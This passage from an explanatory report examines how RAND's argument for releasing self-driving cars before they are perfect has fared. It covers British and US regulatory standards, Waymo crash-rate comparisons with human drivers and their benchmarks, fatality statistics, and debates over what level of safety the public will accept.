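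RAND itself moved from thresholds toward measurement at the request of Uber's self-driving division, which asked for two studies. The first request came in the summer of 2017, shortly before Uber removed the second person from its test cars. It led to a 2018 report, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, which set out what developers could measure in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The report also proposed measuring "roadmanship", meaning how well a car avoids creating danger for others, so that developers could learn about a car's safety before any crash. RAND published the second study, *Safe Enough*, in 2020.

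Uber returned to RAND in the summer of 2019 to ask which ways of showing that a car is acceptably safe would convince which groups. RAND consulted companies, officials and safety researchers, and surveyed the public. The resulting report, *Safe Enough*, treats a threshold such as "better than a human driver" as one approach among several, alongside measurements and evidence that the developer followed a sound process. Both studies addressed how to measure safety, a question Kalra and Groves had left open.

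### The British standard

In Britain, official advisers did use *The Enemy of Good*. The government had asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, how to regulate self-driving vehicles. Their consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2020), quotes Kalra and Groves on the perfect as the enemy of the good and summarizes their comparison of the three thresholds, but gives only the result over 15 years.

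The Commissions asked the public to comment on three possible standards:

- The car is as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- The car does not cause an accident for which a human driver would be liable in negligence.
- The car is safer overall than the average human driver, which specialists call a positive risk balance.

The last of these, a positive risk balance, is RAND's early-release policy without the 10 percent margin, but it did not come from RAND. A German government ethics commission had recommended it in June 2017, and a group of carmakers and developers adopted it in 2019.

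The Commissions cited RAND as a reason to doubt the first standard. They thought it very demanding, because an American study had attributed 94 percent of serious crashes to human error, which would leave only 6 percent for drivers who were being competent and careful. They wrote that many people might be injured by "everyday bad human driving" while the public waited for cars to become that good. They also described situations in which an automated system might do worse than a careful person, such as recognizing a casualty lying on the road.

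The Commissions published the replies in *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). Of 89 respondents, 27 percent preferred "safer than average", 25 percent the careful driver and 6 percent the fault standard, while 43 percent wanted none of the three. Five AI, a British developer, argued, as RAND had, that a lower threshold at the start would let the cars improve through experience on real roads. The law firm BLM objected that a small minority of drivers are involved in most casualties. Those drivers pull the average down, so a car could be safer than average and still be more dangerous than most drivers. BLM also warned that an average can hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. The insurer Direct Line thought that more accidents early on would put people off the cars for a long time. Kalra had also worried about a backlash, but Direct Line used the concern to argue for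 a stricter rule.

In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament required the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, which is close to a positive risk balance, and a car has to meet both standards.

The Act doesn't say how much safer than average a careful and competent driver is, but American figures give a rough idea. Based on the shares Kalra gave Congress, up to about 40 percent of fatal crashes would disappear if nobody drove drunk, distracted or tired. If careful drivers avoided every crash that investigators attribute to human error, the figure would be 94 percent, which would make the standard stricter than RAND's strictest policy. The true value is probably in between, since even good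 drivers make mistakes. A car that is 10 percent safer than average would reduce deaths but still fall well short of the British standard. Parliament chose this standard even though the Commissions had quoted RAND's argument against setting one so high.

### Federal bills and rules in 2026

Congress had still not chosen a standard when the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars on February 4, 2026. Efforts to make it easier to deploy cars without human controls had been "stymied for years" (Shepardson, 2025, *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment*). Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that "inaction is no longer neutral; it is unsafe" (The Washington Times, 2026). His reasoning was the same as RAND's, but he didn't necessarily get it from RAND, since Rosekind had said much the same in 2016.

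A week before the hearing, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in the Los Angeles area. Templeton had thought that a crash involving a child would provoke the worst backlash. The child survived, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The hearing went ahead, and its chairman still called for a federal law. Consumer Reports (2026) wrote to the committee, asking it to put consumers first in any federal framework.

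Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Debbie Dingell are sponsoring the main House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace differing state rules with a national framework. In May, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) described it as a law that could save more than 30,000 lives a year. To save that many, self-driving cars would have to do most of the country's driving and be about 90 percent safer than people. RAND's first scenario does not reach that point until around 2060. The bill was still before Congress that month and will lapse, as the AV START Act did, if it has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) supports a separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes provisions on self-driving trucks.

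Supporters can now cite crash data instead of relying on a model of the future. Waymo told the Senate hearing that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and spoke of a "moral imperative" to make roads safer. In a letter supporting the SELF DRIVE Act, the coalition United for Autonomy (2026) and the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress appealed to growth and American leadership.

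The newest federal proposals address specific driving behaviors. In July 2026, after a series of mishaps, the Trump administration was working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The same month Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced a bill to stop the cars from getting in the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may never appear in crash statistics, and MAVS has no input for such incidents.

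## What later evidence shows about the report's assumptions

### Robotaxis instead of private cars

In RAND's first scenario, consumers start buying self-driving cars in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that year, but as a robotaxi service. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the automated systems carmakers widely sell to private buyers still need a driver who watches the road.

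By September 1, 2026, Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas. It does not disclose its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reproduced by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, according to the company's *From the road* (2026), and 271 million by the end of June.

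That is a pace of about 200 million miles a year, or one mile in every 16,000 that Americans drive. In the rough reconstruction of RAND's model, self-driving cars would account for 12 percent of all driving by now. Human drivers would kill perhaps two to four people over 200 million miles, so even a fleet that never killed anyone would save only that many lives a year. Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives saved in RAND's scenario have yet to be saved.

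Robotaxis also drive empty. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but its cars there drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At that rate, a robotaxi drives about two miles for every mile it carries a passenger. If it were only 10 percent safer per mile and replaced trips in private cars, it would have about 80 percent more crashes than those cars did. A robotaxi with 82 percent fewer crashes per mile would still have about 64 percent fewer crashes overall. Human taxi drivers also travel empty, so replacing them adds fewer miles. But RAND meant its early-release threshold for cars that people own, and it is too low for robotaxis that replace trips in those cars.

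### How safe the cars were when they arrived

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and updates the figures as its mileage grows. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by type:

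| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It estimates that Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96 percent lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and it finds no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse.

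The human benchmark comes from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo. They used police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the robotaxis operate. They included only passenger vehicles, and they left out freeways because robotaxis open to the public did not yet use them. Leaving out freeways raises the human rate, since freeways have fewer crashes per mile. They counted each vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This matches how a robotaxi company would count a crash for its own car, whoever else was involved. They also adjusted for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raised San Francisco's rate from 3.79 to 5.55 per million miles. Waymo has since weighted the benchmark toward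 the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

These steps are all reasonable, but each makes human drivers look worse. The allowance for unreported crashes is the easiest to undo. Without it, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes becomes about 74 percent. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments never included this allowance. The benchmark still doesn't account for the time of day, and it can't separate sober, attentive drivers from the rest.

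In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the mileage from Waymo but used the crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its cars did 4 percent worse. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that uneven police reporting might explain the San Francisco result. That is plausible because Scanlon and colleagues had found that some California police forces pass on few or none of their reports of crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

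Koopman objects that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety features with a human fleet that includes twenty-year-old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested whether the cars' age mattered, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

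In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, through October 2023. They found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). By that measure, Waymo's cars had passed RAND's 75 percent threshold before most Americans could ride in one, though no American rule required it. Waymo never had to choose between a car that was 10 percent safer in 2020 and one that was 90 percent safer in 2040, but its safety page still cites RAND's study to explain why it doesn't wait until the technology is perfect.

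Other companies may still face RAND's choice, but outsiders can't tell. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but neither company published its mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In September 2026, Tesla announced its first million miles without a safety monitor in the car (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). A million miles would be too few to show that Tesla's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because Scanlon and colleagues calculated that even a car with 90 percent fewer would need about 2.4 million.

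### Whether the record covers deaths

RAND counted deaths, but most of the evidence so far concerns injuries. Benchmarks based on the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in 2021 give a rough idea of how often human drivers would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles through June 2026 | Human drivers' involvements per billion miles | Expected involvements |
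|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82 million | 33.2 | 2.7 |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| Austin and Atlanta (at the national rate) | 30 million | 19.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 271 million | | 7.1 |

In 2021, about 0.7 people died for every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. Seven involvements therefore correspond to about five deaths.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its other figures suggest it had at most three. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had 55 fewer. If all three were fatal, luck can't be ruled out by the usual 5 percent standard, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 8 percent of the time. If only one was fatal, the chance of such a fleet having one or none is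 below 1 percent. The true number could be higher than three, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it can't get the police report in time.

The expected number is uncertain as well. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the fatal crash rate in Memphis is 7.5 times Boston's, and that weekend nights are 6.2 times as dangerous as weekday daytimes. The human benchmark for a robotaxi that often operates on Saturday nights would therefore be higher than the one in the table.

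A single crash can also change the result, even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison does not yet include Dallas. If it did, a crash like this would count against the company, just as it would count against a human driver in the benchmark.

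Koopman wrote in 2026 that no company had enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths. That was still true of the figures through June, and Waymo agrees, but it may change soon. A fleet with a quarter of human drivers' death rate needs to drive about 349 million miles for an 80 percent chance of proving that it is safer. At its recent pace, Waymo would have driven roughly that far by early December. If its true death rate is half that of human drivers, it would need about a billion miles.

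These distances are shorter than Kalra and Paddock's partly because of a correction. Scanlon and colleagues pointed out that Kalra and Paddock had compared a fleet's fatal crashes with the number of people killed per mile. They should have used the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile, which was 43 percent higher in 2021. At that year's rates, the correction cuts the distance a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to pass the test from about 219 million miles to 153 million.

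### Where the improvement came from

Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but Waymo's history is evidence against this view. The company began as a Google project in 2009 and tested for eleven years before opening its driverless service to the public. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board, supplemented by simulated collisions. Waymo's 80 percent reduction in injury crashes came after only 7.1 million driverless miles. It has since driven 38 times as far, and the reduction is now 82 percent.

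This comparison is rough. The 2023 figure rests on a handful of injury crashes, so the true reduction at the time could easily have been 70 or 90 percent, and the 2026 figure pools every version of the software since the service began. Waymo has also moved into new cities, and it may have had to improve the software just to keep its safety record from getting worse. The company gives much of the credit to experience on the road, saying in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that this experience led to the principles behind its AI, such as not relying on cameras alone. Even so, Waymo's cars had most of their measured advantage over human drivers before they were common.

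Public use has been better at exposing particular faults. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). But finding a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said it finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions.

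If test fleets can learn this fast, waiting for a much safer car takes less time, and so loses far fewer lives, than RAND assumed. Suppose, in the rough reconstruction, that cars go on sale in 2023 at 80 percent safer than human drivers and reach 90 percent by 2035. If they spread as slowly as RAND's early cars, they save about 776,000 lives by 2070, 64,000 fewer than cars released in 2020 at 10 percent safer. If buyers trust them more and they spread in 30 years instead of 40, as RAND assumed for its nearly perfect cars, they save about 919,000, 79,000 more than the early release. The middle ground that Kalra favored could therefore have been the best policy, even without a backlash.

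Waymo is only one company, and its parent is unusually rich. A poorer developer might need paying customers to keep improving.

### Human drivers and other ways to save lives

Yearly deaths on US roads rose from 36,560 in 2018, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), to 42,939 in 2021, then fell to 39,345 in 2024, by NHTSA's early estimate. Deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.13 to 1.37 and then fell to 1.20, so human drivers were no safer in 2024 than before RAND's report. Kalra and Paddock's worry that human drivers might soon catch up with a slightly safer machine has not come true.

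*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* infers from this stagnation that current methods can achieve little more. But the death rate also depends on how much of the existing safety technology is in people's cars, and on speeding, drunk driving and distraction. Diane Bailey and Ingrid Erickson objected in 2019 that other measures could reduce road deaths too, so the alternative to self-driving cars is not simply today's death toll.

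Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these make up about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo. That is roughly 12 percent of all crashes, slightly more than RAND's early-release car would prevent at the report's lowest safety threshold. A person can still drive a car that has this braking system. It would probably prevent a smaller share of deaths, because the most common fatal crashes on city streets involve pedestrians, intersections or a single vehicle.

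The objection is much weaker against a car that prevents 80 percent of injury crashes. Waymo also replies that nobody has to choose between robotaxis and measures such as lower speed limits or safer roads, since private investors pay for robotaxis and those measures would protect robotaxi passengers too. This is a fair point about money, but legislators' attention is scarcer, and a government that expects robotaxis to solve the problem may put off cheaper measures.

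### How much safety the public wants

Kalra and Groves knew that people might not accept a car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars or human drivers. To be tolerable, a self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe as a human driver, with 75 to 80 percent less risk. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of today's. Waymo's injury record meets the first standard but falls well short of the second.

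Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) offered one explanation. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may still seem to them less safe than driving themselves.

A majority of Americans were still afraid of self-driving vehicles in an early 2025 survey by the motoring organization AAA, which Koopman cites. Passengers in California nevertheless took about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in September 2026. A small minority can fill every robotaxi while the majority, who elect the legislators, stay wary.

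Koopman thinks better publicity won't solve this, because the public is right to care about more than the total number of deaths. He imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, and in every case the car was speeding and had just run a red light. He doesn't expect anything like this to happen, but he argues that almost nobody would call it acceptable, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

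Koopman therefore treats a positive risk balance as one constraint among several, and a car has to meet them all:

- It causes no more harm overall than comparable cars with human drivers.
- It avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.
- It does not shift substantial risk onto any group of road users.
- It has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
- It obeys the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them.
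- It does nothing that could cost a person their license.
- It conforms to the industry's safety standards.
- It does not make transport as a whole more dangerous, for example by adding traffic or drawing passengers away from trains and buses.

A utilitarian can reply that anyone who rejects the cars in Koopman's example is choosing 30,000 additional deaths, and that those victims have families too. Giving extra weight to the young doesn't reverse the result. If each child loses 70 years of life and the average victim today loses 40, the cars would still cut the total from 1.6 million years to 700,000. The utilitarian would also want the company to fix the fault at once, so the choice would rarely be between accepting 10,000 dead children and banning the cars. Public anger also belongs in the calculation if it would keep safer cars off the road.

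This reply is a strong argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the company behaved acceptably, because a company that saves many lives is still answerable for reckless conduct.

So far, the injury figures don't show the shift in risk that Koopman worries about, since pedestrians and cyclists are among those who benefit most from Waymo's cars. The incidents at construction sites and around school buses are closer to his concern, because they involve broken rules and, with the school buses, children. These incidents hardly appear in crash statistics.

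Koopman sees no reason to hold a car back for further improvement in overall safety once it is at least as safe as human drivers. Once it also meets all the other constraints, he too says that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good.
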